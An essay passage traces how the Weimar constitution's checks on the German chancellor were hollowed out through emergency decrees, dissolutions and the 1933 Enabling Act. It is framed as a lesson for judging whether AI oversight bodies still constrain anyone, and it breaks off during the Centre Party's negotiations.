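# How the German Chancellor Escaped His Constraints, 1919 to 1945, and How to Tell Whether AI Oversight Bodies Still Work

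## The chancellor's office and the checks on it in 1919

The German chancellor (*Reichskanzler*) headed the national government under the constitution that an elected assembly adopted at Weimar on 31 July 1919, by 262 votes to 75. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and kept the title until 1945. By August 1934 nobody in Germany had a working legal means to refuse his decisions, reverse them or remove him. Yet no one had repealed the constitution, and most of the offices and laws meant to restrain a chancellor still formally existed.

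How can one tell when a body that still has its mandate on paper has stopped constraining anyone? People now have reason to ask this about artificial intelligence. Boards, trusts and outside evaluators check the companies that build advanced AI systems, governments have their own testing institutes and regulators, and any of these could keep its charter after losing its influence. Germany is a useful case because it began with a written list of powers, each with a named holder, and because historians know how it ended.

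A check is a power that lets someone other than the office-holder refuse, reverse or punish a decision, or remove the office-holder. The holder of a check is the person or body entitled to use it.

### The offices

Until the empire collapsed in 1918, the chancellor was the only minister, and the heads of departments were his subordinates. The Weimar assembly gave him fellow ministers. He set the policy guidelines and answered to parliament for them, and each minister ran a department within those guidelines (Article 56). Bills went to the whole cabinet (Article 57), which decided by majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie (Article 58). The ministers could therefore outvote the chancellor, but he could ask the president to dismiss them.

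That head of state was the Reich President. Voters elected him directly for seven-year terms, with no limit on re-election. He commanded the armed forces, appointed officials and officers, and appointed and dismissed the chancellor. Hugo Preuss, the liberal lawyer who drafted the constitution, wanted a president strong enough to balance parliament. Hugo Haase, speaking for the Independent Social Democrats, wanted no president at all. He argued that either the office would be an ornament the republic could not afford, or its occupant would exceed his powers and drift towards personal rule.

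The Reichstag, the parliament, passed the laws and could force the chancellor out. Men and women over twenty elected it for four years by proportional representation, which gives each party seats in proportion to its share of the vote.

The Reichsrat was the chamber of the states (*Länder*), such as Prussia and Bavaria. Its members came from the state governments, but Prussia's provincial administrations were to appoint half of the Prussian members. No state could have more than two-fifths of the votes, a limit that affected only Prussia.

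Finally, Article 108 called for a State Court (*Staatsgerichtshof*), which would try a president, chancellor or minister whom the Reichstag accused of breaking the constitution or a law. It would also settle disputes between the national government and a state. The English translation in the Constitute Project's *Germany (Prussia) 1919 Historical* (1919) uses "Imperial" for "Reich" and "High Court of Judicature" for the State Court.

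### Four questions to ask of any check

For each check on the chancellor in 1919, this section describes who held it, what triggered it, what the holder needed to use it (information, staff, money, a majority or protection from dismissal), and what followed when the holder used it.

| Check | Holder | What sets it off | What the holder needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal (Art. 53) | Reich President | His own judgment; the article lists no grounds | Someone willing to take the post | The chancellor leaves office |
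| Confidence (Art. 54) | Reichstag | A motion against the chancellor or a minister | A sitting house and a simple majority | The target must resign |
| Countersignature (Art. 50) | Chancellor or the competent minister | Any order of the president | Readiness to refuse and risk dismissal | Without a signature the order is void |
| Revocation of emergency measures (Art. 48) | Reichstag | The president's report of a measure | Prompt notice, a sitting house, a simple majority | The president must revoke the measure |
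| Laws and budget (Arts. 68, 85, 87) | Reichstag | A bill, or the approach of a new fiscal year | A majority and honest accounts | Without a statute, no new law, budget or loan |
| Inquiry (Arts. 33–35) | Reichstag; a fifth of its members can compel one | Any matter the members choose | Government files and witnesses | Public evidence, but no penalty |
| Objection to laws (Art. 74) | Reichsrat | A law the Reichstag has passed | A majority within two weeks, and written reasons within two more | The Reichstag must vote again |
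| Accusation (Art. 59) | Reichstag accuses, State Court judges | A wrongful breach of the constitution or a statute | 100 signatures, a two-thirds vote and a functioning court | A verdict; the article fixes no penalty |
| Elections (Arts. 22, 23, 25) | Voters | The end of a four-year term, or a dissolution | A secret ballot and freedom to campaign | A new Reichstag, which may remove the chancellor |

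### How the checks worked

The president and the Reichstag could each remove a chancellor without the other's consent. The president appointed the chancellor without any vote in parliament. Article 54 of the constitution required the chancellor to have the Reichstag's confidence, but he had to resign only if the deputies withdrew it by "express resolution". A chancellor whom most deputies disliked could therefore stay until they voted against him. The deputies did not have to agree on a successor first, so parties with nothing else in common could bring down a government and leave the president to pick the next one. West Germany's postwar constitution closed this gap by allowing parliament to remove a chancellor only by electing a new one.

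Article 85 required the budget to be set by statute before each fiscal year began, normally for one year only, so the cabinet had to keep returning to the Reichstag for approval. Article 87 required a statute for any loan. If deputies did nothing, the cabinet had no lawful budget. The budget requirement was therefore one of the few checks that worked even when the body holding it was passive.

Amending the constitution took more than a simple majority. Article 76 required two-thirds of the legal membership to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour, so four-ninths of the members could be enough. In a house of 450, that meant 200 votes with 300 members present. The rule was therefore vulnerable in both the count of votes and the count of members present. Since any article could be amended this way, the Reichstag could also change the checks themselves.

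Countersignature restrained both the president and the chancellor. The chancellor or a minister had to sign the president's orders, and the chancellor, who had no emergency power of his own under Article 48, could get an emergency decree only if the president issued one. The rule was weak because the president could dismiss the chancellor. In 1919 the parties of the right wanted to let the president dissolve the Reichstag or call a referendum without any signature, arguing that he could always form a cabinet that would sign. Preuss kept the requirement but partly conceded their point, saying that a president who wanted to act against his ministers should have to find others who would take responsibility. The signature therefore gave the Reichstag somebody to hold to account, but it would not stop a determined president. Nor would it check either office if the president and chancellor agreed,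 or if one man held both posts.

Article 48 let the president take "the necessary measures" when public safety was seriously disturbed or threatened, use troops, and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression, assembly and association. He had to inform the Reichstag immediately and had no discretion to keep a measure it wanted revoked. *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* (1919) says that the measures "sind auf Verlangen des Reichstags außer Kraft zu setzen" (are to be put out of force at the Reichstag's demand). An ordinary majority was enough. But a decree took effect before deputies debated it, which mattered a good deal once chancellors began to govern by decree in 1930.

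The Reichsrat was fairly independent of the chancellor but weaker than its place in the constitution suggests. Ministries had to keep it informed (Article 67), and a third of its members could force a meeting. Its members came from state governments that answered to their own parliaments, so the chancellor could not simply dismiss them. However, the Reichsrat could not remove a chancellor or revoke a decree. The cabinet could introduce a bill over its opposition, provided it told the Reichstag of the objection. If the Reichsrat objected to a law the Reichstag had passed and the two chambers could not agree, the president could call a referendum or let the law lapse. If two-thirds of the Reichstag voted to override the objection, he had to publish the law or call a referendum.

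The Reichstag could accuse a chancellor before the State Court only with the majority needed to amend the constitution, but it could remove him with a simple majority. Any Reichstag able to put him on trial could therefore already have voted him out, so in practice the trial was a threat to former chancellors. The Reichstag also could not bring an ordinary suit against the president or the cabinet, because Article 19 covered only disputes within a state, between states, or between a state and the national government.

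### Dissolution

Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag, "but only once upon the same ground". It did not say who decided what counted as the same ground. According to the legal commentary *Decision of the German Federal Constitutional Court of 25 August 2005*, Weimar presidents could dissolve parliament "without serious legal boundaries", and instability followed.

The president's power to dissolve the Reichstag belongs beside the table because the Reichstag held so many of the checks listed there. It could withdraw confidence from the chancellor, demand that the president revoke a decree, pass laws, open inquiries and bring accusations, and a single dissolution order could stop it from doing any of these. An election had to follow within sixty days of a dissolution, and the new Reichstag had to meet within thirty days of the election. For up to ninety days, then, a chancellor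 could face no vote of confidence and the president no demand to revoke a decree. The dissolution order needed a countersignature, but a chancellor about to lose a vote of confidence had every reason to supply it, so his escape depended on whether the president would side with him.

The assembly provided for two standing committees with powers of inquiry to cover the gap between parliaments. The foreign affairs committee could keep working after a dissolution. The other committee was to protect parliament's rights against the government between sessions and after the end of a term, but the 1919 wording did not mention dissolution. *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* prints the missing words in square brackets, apparently as a later addition. Deputies were also less protected after a dissolution. Article 36 protected them at all times from prosecution for their votes and speeches, but Article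 37 protected them from arrest only "during the session period".

The Reichstag could vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the voters to remove the president, and that vote suspended him from office at once. If the voters refused, their refusal counted as his re-election and the Reichstag was dissolved, so deputies would have had to risk their own seats to use this power.

### Hollowing

A body's legal form is what it is and what it may do under a constitution, statute, charter or contract. Hollowing is the process by which a check keeps its legal form but its holder becomes unable to use it, or stops using it. Article 54 would be hollowed if its wording stayed the same but the police held enough deputies in custody to prevent a majority. It would also be hollowed if no deputies were in custody but they dreaded a new election so much that they would not vote against any chancellor.

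Openly abolishing a check is easier to see than hollowing it out, because the repeal appears in the law gazette and has a clear date. Abolition may do more damage, but it does not mislead people about what protection they have left.

A check that was never strong looks much like a hollowed one, since in both cases an impressive provision restrains nobody. The Reichsrat, for example, never had the power to remove a chancellor under the 1919 constitution, so nobody took that power away. To call a check hollowed, one has to show that at least one of the four answers used to be better: that someone else once held the check, that the holder once had files, money or a majority that have since gone, or that using the check once had consequences that no longer follow. Without that baseline, a critic may blame the people in office for the drafters' fault, or the reverse.

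Historians disagree about whether the Weimar presidency was flawed from the start. Stirk, in *Hugo Preuss, German Political Thought and the Weimar Constitution*, defends the draftsman, arguing that Preuss had good democratic reasons for a directly elected president and that the later trouble came from people who reinterpreted the office against his intentions. On that reading, the checks on the president were sound until others weakened them. The articles support Stirk up to a point, since none of them called for a president to govern against parliament, but little in them prevented it. From the beginning, the text let the president choose any chancellor and dissolve parliament with no judge to review the decision. The drafters seem to have relied on a president's restraint where they might have required it.

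How often a holder uses a check is poor evidence of whether the check works. If a chancellor resigns the night before a confidence vote he expects to lose, Article 54 has forced him out, though the record will show no vote. Better evidence is whether the holder could still use the check, and whether the chancellor behaves as if the holder might.

### What the text left open in August 1919

When the constitution took effect on 14 August 1919, several of its provisions depended on laws that had not yet been written. Article 48 left the details of emergency power to a statute. Commentators at the time accepted that until this statute existed, the president alone judged whether there was an emergency and which measures it required. Article 107 called for administrative courts to protect individuals against official orders, also under future statutes. For the State Court, Article 172 provided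 a temporary senate of seven members, four elected by the Reichstag and three by the Supreme Court from among its own judges. The chronology *The Weimar Republic* dates the Reichstag's right to take a government or president to the State Court from the law of 9 July 1921, nearly two years after the constitution provided for it.

The presidency was provisional as well. Article 41 provided for the whole people to elect the president, and Preuss's case for a strong president rested on that popular mandate. But the assembly had elected the sitting president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, on 11 February 1919, and Article 180 kept him in office until the first popularly elected president could take over. The constitution set no date for that election.

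## How the chancellor came to depend on the president alone, 1930 to 1932

Germany's last cabinet with a parliamentary majority, led by the Social Democrat Hermann Müller, resigned on 27 March 1930. His coalition broke up over unemployment insurance because the People's Party, which was close to business, wanted lower benefits and the Social Democrats wanted higher contributions. Paul von Hindenburg, the retired field marshal who had been Reich President since 1925, replaced Müller with Heinrich Brüning, the leader of the Centre Party's deputies. Brüning had no majority, but for a few months he gathered just enough votes from the right. According to Winkler's *Politik ohne Alternative* (1986), Hindenburg's closest advisers had resolved that as soon as Brüning lost his votes in parliament, they would give him the emergency powers they had refused Müller.

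Historians call Brüning's government and the two that followed it presidential cabinets, because they ruled by emergency decree without a majority in the Reichstag.

### Appointment, decree and dissolution

The president could appoint a chancellor (Article 53), issue emergency decrees (Article 48) and dissolve the Reichstag (Article 25). Together, these powers let him protect both his chancellor and his decrees from a hostile parliament.

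When the chancellor lost a vote on a bill, the president could enact the bill by decree, with the chancellor's countersignature. If the Reichstag demanded repeal, the president could repeal the decree, dissolve the house and issue a similar decree, which stayed in force at least until a new Reichstag met. The new house could demand repeal again, but its members had just fought one election and knew that the demand might lead to another. Each new decree could also supply a new ground for dissolution, so the limit in Article 25 gave little protection.

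The budget should have been a harder constraint to avoid, because it required a statute. But lawyers of the period disagreed about whether an emergency decree could replace that statute (Schneider 1953, *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*). Brüning's first emergency decrees were about the budget.

### July 1930

The bill that Brüning lost was meant to close the deficit in the 1930 budget, partly with a poll tax. On the morning of 16 July, before the vote, Hindenburg received him and renewed an authority he had already given. Neue Mannheimer Zeitung's *Besondere Vollmachten für den Reichskanzler* (1930) printed the terms that evening. If the Reichstag refused the programme, Brüning could enact it by decree, and the decrees had been ready for two days. If the Reichstag annulled them, he could dissolve it. He could also dissolve it after a vote of no confidence or "other significant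 political events".

A compromise was still conceivable. Müller and his colleague Rudolf Breitscheid had told the Centre Party in a letter that the Social Democrats were prepared to agree if the government dropped the poll tax. The Centre's negotiator replied that he saw no basis for a deal.

The Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s chronology *July 1930*. (Time's *Germany*, a report from the same month, gives the government 204 votes.) Brüning told the deputies that the government no longer placed any value on the debate, and President Hindenburg put the programme into force by decree. Breitscheid accused him of creating a "veiled dictatorship". Time also reported that presidents had used Article 48 before, 138 times under Friedrich Ebert and seven times under Hindenburg, always with the Reichstag's consent.

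Two days later the Reichstag debated a Social Democratic motion to annul the decrees. Speakers disagreed over what counted as a threat to public security. Otto Landsberg, for the Social Democrats, argued that the president could use Article 48 only to restore order, and that the cabinet had used it to bring in one tax for the People's Party and another for the Democrats. Joseph Wirth, the interior minister, answered that no majority was possible in this Reichstag, that this was an emergency, and that he took the judgment on his own conscience. The finance minister, Hermann Dietrich, added that order would soon break down if the deficit kept growing.

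Both arguments had weaknesses. Landsberg's reading was closer to the wording of Article 48, but Ebert's governments had already used the article for economic measures in the crisis of 1923, and Landsberg's own party had been in some of those governments. Wirth's claim was weaker than it sounded, because the Reichstag had rejected only one bill, and its largest party had offered to discuss another. He also conceded, correctly, that a majority would be much harder to find after a new election.

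The motion to annul the decrees passed by 236 to 221. (*236 gegen 221 Stimmen*, a report in the Mitteldeutsche Neueste Nachrichten, has 227 in its headline, a misprint.) If eight deputies had voted the other way, the decrees would have stood. The German Nationalists, the main conservative party, had the deciding votes, and they split. The day before, their leader, Alfred Hugenberg, had offered to postpone the vote until September if Brüning formed a properly right-wing cabinet and the parties changed the government of Prussia. Brüning declined. Hugenberg's wing voted for annulment, while a group around Count Westarp backed the government.

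Brüning then opened a red folder and took out a dissolution order that Hindenburg had already signed. Its stated reason was that the Reichstag had that day demanded the repeal of the president's decrees, which Article 48 entitled it to do.

Hindenburg obeyed Article 48 to the letter by repealing the decrees of 16 July. The chancellery's file on the article, catalogued by Archivportal-D, contains the repeal and legal opinions the government had collected, including one by the constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt. On 26 July Hindenburg issued the programme again in modified form. The Reichstag that could have objected no longer existed, and the next one did not have to meet until mid-October.

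The annulment power thus lost its effect within ten days, though its wording never changed. The president still had to report his decrees, and the Reichstag still had the power to annul them and the majority to do so. But annulling a decree, which until then ought to have ended the matter, now led to a dissolution and a second decree.

### Why the Social Democrats tolerated Brüning

The election of 14 September 1930 raised the Nazis from 12 seats to 107, and the Communists won 77. Brüning now needed the Nazis or the Social Democrats for a majority. He and the army leadership regarded the Social Democrats as the lesser evil, and the Social Democrats came to see him the same way. From October 1930 until he fell in May 1932, they held no ministries but voted against the motions that would have brought him down or repealed his decrees. They insisted that this did not mean they had confidence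 in his ministers or approved of his programme.

Their main reason was Prussia, by far the largest state. A coalition of Social Democrats, the Centre and the small liberal State Party governed it under Otto Braun, and his interior minister, Carl Severing, controlled the Prussian police. Winkler calls the police the state's most important weapon against the Nazis. If the Social Democrats toppled a Centre chancellor in the Reich, the Centre would very probably leave Braun's coalition, and the Social Democrats would then lose control of the police.

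Brüning used the Prussian coalition to put pressure on the Social Democrats. On 30 November 1930 he told his cabinet that the Social Democrats would have to supply the majority for his next emergency decree, and that if they refused, the Centre would reopen the question of the coalition. A Prussian state secretary confirmed that Braun was fully aware of this. The decree came out on 1 December. The Nazis, the German Nationalists and the Communists moved to repeal it, but the Social Democrats voted the motions down, and the Reichstag chose to adjourn until February. Under Article 24 of *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs*, the Reichstag itself decided when to end a session and when to return.

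Prominent Social Democrats defended this openly. Ernst Heilmann, who led the party's deputies in the Prussian parliament, wrote that until the next election "the Reichstag does not function in reality", and that Article 48 automatically replaced its right to legislate. The party's newspaper, *Vorwärts*, ran a comment headed "Holidays from the Reichstag", which said people should be glad to hear nothing from it. Braun, who had criticised Ebert for using Article 48 too often, compared it on the radio to an emergency valve that should be open only until the crisis had passed.

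Historians disagree about whether the Social Democrats were right to tolerate Brüning's government. Winkler argues that they had no alternative as long as they wanted to keep power in Prussia, which they needed to fight the Nazis effectively. Critics reply that toleration helped to weaken the Reichstag, and that by supporting Brüning's unpopular austerity the party drove voters to the extremist parties. Schönhoven, in *Strategie des Nichtstuns*, warns against judging the politicians of 1930 by what happened after 1933, which they could hardly have foreseen.

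In December 1930 Georg Decker, who defended the Social Democrats' policy of tolerating Brüning's government, wrote in the party's theoretical journal that the hardest part was telling when toleration still saved democracy and when it began to endanger it. He added that if a governing minority got its way by threatening to abolish democracy, the dictatorship was already there. So people in the party could see the danger to parliament within three months of the September election. But Decker named no event that would show the policy had gone too far, and the party never settled on one. In March 1931 it let Brüning have the money for a second armoured cruiser, although the first had set the party against its own chancellor in 1928. Its left wing broke away that autumn.

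Toleration left parliament with limited influence over Brüning. He needed the Social Democrats' votes, or at least their patience, and he planned around that need. But if their deputies had revolted, they would have lost power in Prussia and faced an election likely to favour the Nazis, and he could remind them of this.

### Laws, decrees and sittings

The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and 5 in 1932, by Schneider's count. The president issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. The Reichstag met 94 times in 1930 and 13 times in 1932.

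Textbooks often give 44 emergency decrees for 1931 and 66 for 1932. Totals probably differ between sources because authors disagree about what counts as a separate decree. By any of these counts, decrees began to outnumber laws during 1931 and had nearly replaced them a year later.

The numbers are a rough measure, because a decree could be a minor order or a whole economic programme. They also don't show that, as Schneider points out, the decrees increasingly authorised the cabinet to issue further rules by itself, including rules that changed the decree. Some lawmaking had therefore passed from parliament to the president, and then from the president to the chancellor and his ministers.

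The Reichstag sat less often in 1931 mainly because its deputies voted to adjourn. It sat less often in 1932 because the president dissolved it twice, leaving the country without a Reichstag for much of the second half of the year.

### The president drops Brüning

Hindenburg won re-election against Hitler in the spring of 1932 with the support of the Social Democrats, whose slogan was "Beat Hitler! Therefore vote for Hindenburg!" They had backed him to keep the chancellor in office, but within weeks he forced the chancellor out.

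Kurt von Schleicher, a general with great influence over the president, wanted a more authoritarian cabinet that the Nazis would support. Brüning had just banned the party's paramilitary forces, the SA and the SS, which made such an arrangement harder. The immediate quarrel was over a plan to settle farmers on land east of the Elbe. On 29 May Hindenburg demanded Brüning's resignation, and Brüning resigned, although the Reichstag had never withdrawn its confidence in him.

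Brüning had governed for almost two years by decrees that depended on President Hindenburg's signature. When Hindenburg withdrew his support, nothing else could keep Brüning in office.

### Prussia

Franz von Papen became chancellor on 1 June 1932. Only the German Nationalists would tolerate him. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag within days, and Papen lifted the ban on the SA and the SS.

Braun's government in Prussia had lost its majority in the April state election, but the new state parliament could not agree on a successor, so Braun's ministers stayed on as caretakers. On 20 July Hindenburg issued a decree under Article 48 that removed them and made Papen Reich Commissioner for Prussia. Papen now controlled the Prussian police. The Reichstag could not demand repeal, because the election was eleven days away.

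The Social Democrats did not resist by force or call a general strike. Wilhelm Hoegner, one of their deputies, later wrote, "We offered no resistance." They had left Brüning's decrees standing to keep control of the Prussian police, which they had now lost by decree.

They went to court instead. Prussia sued before the State Court the next day, and the court gave its ruling on 25 October 1932. Article 48 contained two separate powers, and the judges treated them differently:

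- **Forcing a state to do its duty (paragraph 1).** The court found that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the Reich, so the president had no right to dismiss its government on this ground.
- **Emergency measures (paragraph 2).** The court accepted that public order in Prussia was in danger and that the president had not abused his discretion. He could therefore put a commissioner in charge for a time.

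Braun's ministers remained the lawful government and could represent Prussia in the Reichsrat and in dealings with other states, but the commissioner kept control of the administration inside Prussia.

The part of the ruling that favoured Papen needed no enforcement, since his commissioners already held the ministries and the police. Braun's ministers did go back to speaking for Prussia in the Reichsrat, but neither Hindenburg nor Papen withdrew or amended the decree of 20 July, even though the court had found the ministers' dismissal unlawful. The court could not make them, because Article 19 left enforcement to the president, who had issued the decree. In the English of *The Reich Constitution of August 11th 1919* (1919), "The Reich president executes decisions of the Reich state court."

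Schmitt, who had represented the national government, and the lawyer Ernst Rudolf Huber argued that the case proved courts unfit to settle struggles for power. The facts also fit a simpler explanation, that the judges had let the commissioner keep everything that mattered in practice and had no way to enforce the rest of their ruling.

### The vote of 12 September 1932

The election of 31 July 1932 made the Nazis the largest party, with 37.4 per cent of the vote. Hitler demanded the chancellorship, and on 13 August Hindenburg turned him down. Papen stayed on as chancellor, with hardly any support in the new Reichstag.

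On 12 September the Communist deputy Ernst Torgler moved to repeal Papen's latest economic decree and to withdraw confidence from his government. Papen had a dissolution order ready and tried to hand it to the Reichstag's president, the Nazi Hermann Göring, who said that voting had already begun and ignored him. Papen put the order on Göring's desk and walked out.

Papen lost the vote by 512 to 42 in most accounts and by 513 to 32 in others, with five abstentions in both. Göring declared the dissolution void, arguing that a chancellor the Reichstag had voted out could not countersign it. Papen replied that the order had taken effect when it reached Göring's desk, before the vote was complete. Papen's view prevailed, and a new election was held on 6 November.

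The reason for the dissolution had also changed: Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag in 1930 because it had annulled his decrees, but this time he cited the danger that it would do so.

More than nine in ten of the deputies who voted had tried to remove Papen, but he was still chancellor the next morning. Brüning had still needed to keep the Social Democrats from voting against him, whereas Papen could stay in office with nearly the whole house against him, provided the president supported him.

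### Papen and Schleicher

The president stood by Papen for another eleven weeks. The Nazis lost votes in November, but no majority emerged. Hitler again asked for the chancellorship. According to the official account of his meeting with Hindenburg on 19 November, which Schneider prints, Hitler said he expected the Reichstag to pass an enabling act, a law letting the cabinet legislate. Hindenburg wanted him to find a majority first, and the talks failed.

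Papen then proposed to put off new elections indefinitely and suppress the opposition by force. Hindenburg was not firmly opposed, but Schleicher doubted that the army could contain an uprising, and Hindenburg dropped Papen. Schleicher became chancellor on 3 December.

Schleicher survived a short session of the Reichstag in December 1932. In January, expecting a vote of no confidence, he asked Hindenburg to dissolve it and declare a long state of emergency without an elected parliament. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned on 28 January 1933. Papen, who resented Schleicher for his own fall from office, had spent the month persuading Hindenburg that conservative ministers could keep Hitler in check. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January.

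The president could still restrain a chancellor in these years. Within nine months, Hindenburg removed Brüning, refused Hitler twice, gave up Papen and denied Schleicher the order he needed. But he did not have to explain himself to anyone or win a vote, and his decisions depended heavily on whom he listened to. Large landowners and army leaders had what Schmitt called access to the ruler, a phrase that Winkler borrows. Schleicher used that access against two chancellors, and Papen then used it against Schleicher.

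### What a newspaper reader could have recorded by the end of 1932

Much of this was public at the time. On 19 July 1930, Sun (Auckland)'s *Reichstag Dissolved* (1930) reported the Reichstag's vote and its dissolution. The law gazette published the decrees, and the register of parliamentary papers kept by the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek lists each of those from 1931, so anyone could have counted them.

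| Date | What a reader could have noted | Check concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1930 | The chancellor has advance permission to legislate by decree and dissolve parliament | Laws and budget |
| 18 July 1930 | The president dissolves the Reichstag for annulling his decrees | Revocation of decrees |
| 26 July 1930 | The programme returns by decree while no Reichstag exists | Revocation of decrees |
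| December 1930 | Deputies vote down repeal motions, then adjourn until February | Revocation of decrees |
| End of 1931 | Decrees outnumber laws for the year | Laws and budget |
| 30 May 1932 | A chancellor goes without a defeat in parliament | Confidence |
| 20 July 1932 | The chancellor takes over Prussia by decree | Independence of the states |
| 12 September 1932 | A chancellor loses by more than 450 votes and stays | Confidence |
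| After 25 October 1932 | A decree stands unamended although the court has found part of it unlawful | State Court |
| End of 1932 | Five laws in the year, and 13 sittings | Laws and budget |

The reader could not have known what Brüning told his cabinet about the Prussian coalition, or what Schleicher and Papen said to Hindenburg in private. An honest list would also have included evidence on the other side. Germany held two national elections in 1932, opposition newspapers still appeared, a court had ruled partly against the government, and the Nazis had lost two million votes between July and November. The president had twice refused to make Hitler chancellor, most recently in November.

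## How parliament gave away its power to make laws, March 1933

When Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, the cabinet contained only two other Nazis. Wilhelm Frick had the interior ministry, and Hermann Göring had no national ministry but took charge of the Prussian police. Papen became vice-chancellor and commissioner for Prussia. Hugenberg, the leader of the German Nationalists, took the economics and agriculture ministries, and the other ministers were conservatives or officials without a party. Papen and his allies counted on two limits on Hitler. The non-Nazi ministers could outvote him under Article 58 of the constitution, and Hindenburg, who had twice refused to appoint him the year before, could dismiss him.

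The cabinet minutes, printed in Morsey's *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010), show what these conservatives wanted from Hitler. At the first meeting Hugenberg proposed suppressing the Communist Party so that the rest of the Reichstag would pass an enabling act. Hitler was more cautious because he feared a general strike. The next day Papen suggested deciding at once that the coming election would be the last and that parliamentary government would not return. Hitler promised this, and also that the election result would not change the make-up of the cabinet.

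The ministers who were supposed to contain Hitler also wanted to be rid of parliament. Without it, only the president and the ministers themselves would be left to restrain him.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree

Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February. On the evening of 27 February, six days before the election, a fire destroyed its chamber, and the government blamed the Communists. Hindenburg signed an emergency decree the next day.

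The first paragraph of the Reichstag Fire Decree suspended "until further notice" personal liberty, the privacy of the home, the secrecy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and the protection of property. These were all the rights that Article 48 allowed a president to suspend temporarily. The police could now detain people, search houses and close newspapers beyond the ordinary legal limits. The second paragraph let the national government take over a state's powers if that state failed to take the measures needed to restore order. Papen had needed a presidential decree to seize Prussia in 1932, but Hitler's cabinet could now take over any such state without going back to the president.

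Nobody ever repealed the decree. Otto Meissner, who ran the president's office, claimed in his memoirs that it soon lapsed, but Schneider corrects him. The Reichstag could have demanded its repeal by a simple majority, but no Reichstag sat until 21 March, and the government parties controlled the new one.

The Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote on 5 March and the German Nationalists 8 per cent. Together they had 341 of the 647 seats, enough to pass ordinary laws. The Communists won 81 seats, but the government kept all their deputies out of parliament, and the police were holding many of them. Frick joked in a speech that more useful work in concentration camps would keep the Communists from attending.

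### How the draft grew

Hitler told the cabinet on 7 March that it needed an enabling act passed by a two-thirds majority. The Reichstag had passed two such acts during the crisis of 1923, each letting the cabinet make rules with the force of law. The first covered only financial, economic and social matters.

On 15 March Frick proposed a text that, as Schneider shows, copied the second act of 1923 almost word for word. It would have allowed the government to take the "measures" it thought necessary in view of the distress of people and state, even if they departed from the constitution. Johannes Popitz, the commissioner at the Prussian finance ministry, wanted orders made under the act to count as statutes for the budget and loans. His addition settled the old dispute about decrees and the budget in the government's favour. Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister, later wrote that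 he and Popitz had tried to keep the budget and loans out of the act, but the minutes record Popitz arguing to include them.

The interior ministry produced two more drafts on 18 March. One still tied the power to the distress of people and Reich. The other, which the cabinet approved on 20 March, mentioned distress only in the title. It let the government pass laws itself, on any subject, instead of issuing orders under a law. In November 1932 Hitler had written to Meissner that a chancellor should seek an enabling act limited in its task and its duration, but the approved draft limited only the duration.

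### The five articles

The Act of 24 March 1933 was short:

- Article 1 allowed the cabinet to pass national laws, including the budget and loan statutes that had required the Reichstag.
- Article 2 allowed those laws to depart from the constitution, provided that they did not deal with the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat as such. The president's rights were to remain unaffected.
- Article 3 had the chancellor, instead of the president, sign and publish the cabinet's laws, and exempted them from the constitution's rules on lawmaking.
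- Article 4 removed the need for parliament's consent to treaties that touched on national legislation.
- Article 5 set an expiry date of 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced "the present" one.

A common English translation makes the limits in the second article look much stronger than they were. In German History Sources' *Nazi Enabling Act*, the cabinet's laws may depart from the constitution provided that the two chambers "have no objection", which would have given each a veto. The German text, in the Reichsgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Behebung der Not von Volk und Reich* (1933), protects only the "Einrichtung" (institution) of the chambers, so neither had to agree to the laws.

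The third article weakened the president's rights, although the same law guaranteed them. On 15 March Hugenberg had asked whether the president would take part in making the new laws. Meissner, speaking for the president's office, answered that this was unnecessary and that Hindenburg would not ask for it, which gave up the president's signature before anyone in parliament could defend it. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, was dismayed, and Papen promised to take the matter up, but the text did not change.

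### The two-thirds majority

Article 76 required two-thirds attendance as well as a two-thirds vote. Frick worked out that 432 deputies would have to attend if the Communists counted as members, and 378 if they did not. Göring suggested throwing a few Social Democrats out of the chamber, but Schneider points out that this would have made the required attendance harder to reach.

The main danger for the government was a boycott, because the Reichstag could not amend the constitution if 216 deputies stayed away. The Communists and Social Democrats had 201 seats between them, so a boycott would have succeeded if the Bavarian People's Party, with 19, had joined them.

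Frick responded by having the Reichstag's rules changed. Its president, Göring, could now exclude members who missed a sitting without leave, and members liable to exclusion would count as present. Only the Social Democrats opposed the change in committee. The Centre's spokesman, Johannes Bell, argued that some other body would decide whether it amounted to a constitutional amendment. The change plainly contradicted Article 76, and Schneider dates parliament's abandonment of the Weimar constitution to the vote on the new rules, which came before the vote on the Act.

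On 23 March the government did not need the new rule. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 94 attended, and the others were in custody or had fled. The party asked the house to demand the release of ten named colleagues. The government parties voted the motion down, and the Centre abstained because it did not know which of the ten faced criminal charges.

The Act passed by 444 votes to 94. Göring announced that the house had 566 members, leaving out the 81 Communists, although no law yet allowed him to cancel their seats. He also calculated the two-thirds majority from the minimum attendance instead of the number of deputies present. Counted correctly, the vote still met both requirements, with 538 deputies present where 432 were needed and 444 votes in favour where 359 were needed.

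The Act would have passed even if every absent Communist and Social Democrat had come and voted no, because it won 444 votes and would have needed 430. The result therefore depended on the parties in the middle. But the arrests had weakened the Centre's position. Its 72 votes and those of the Social Democrats present were too few to stop the Act without another party's help, though the two parties could have defeated it together if the 26 missing Social Democrats had been there.

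### What the Centre asked for and got

On 7 March Göring had told the cabinet that the Centre should be warned that all its civil servants would lose their posts if it refused to support the bill. Hitler was more polite when he met the party's leader, the priest Ludwig Kaas, on 20 and 22 March. The Centre's leaders thought the bill's text could hardly be changed, but they wanted some role for the president, a clear definition of "present government", exemptions for schools and churches, and a small committee that would see planned laws.

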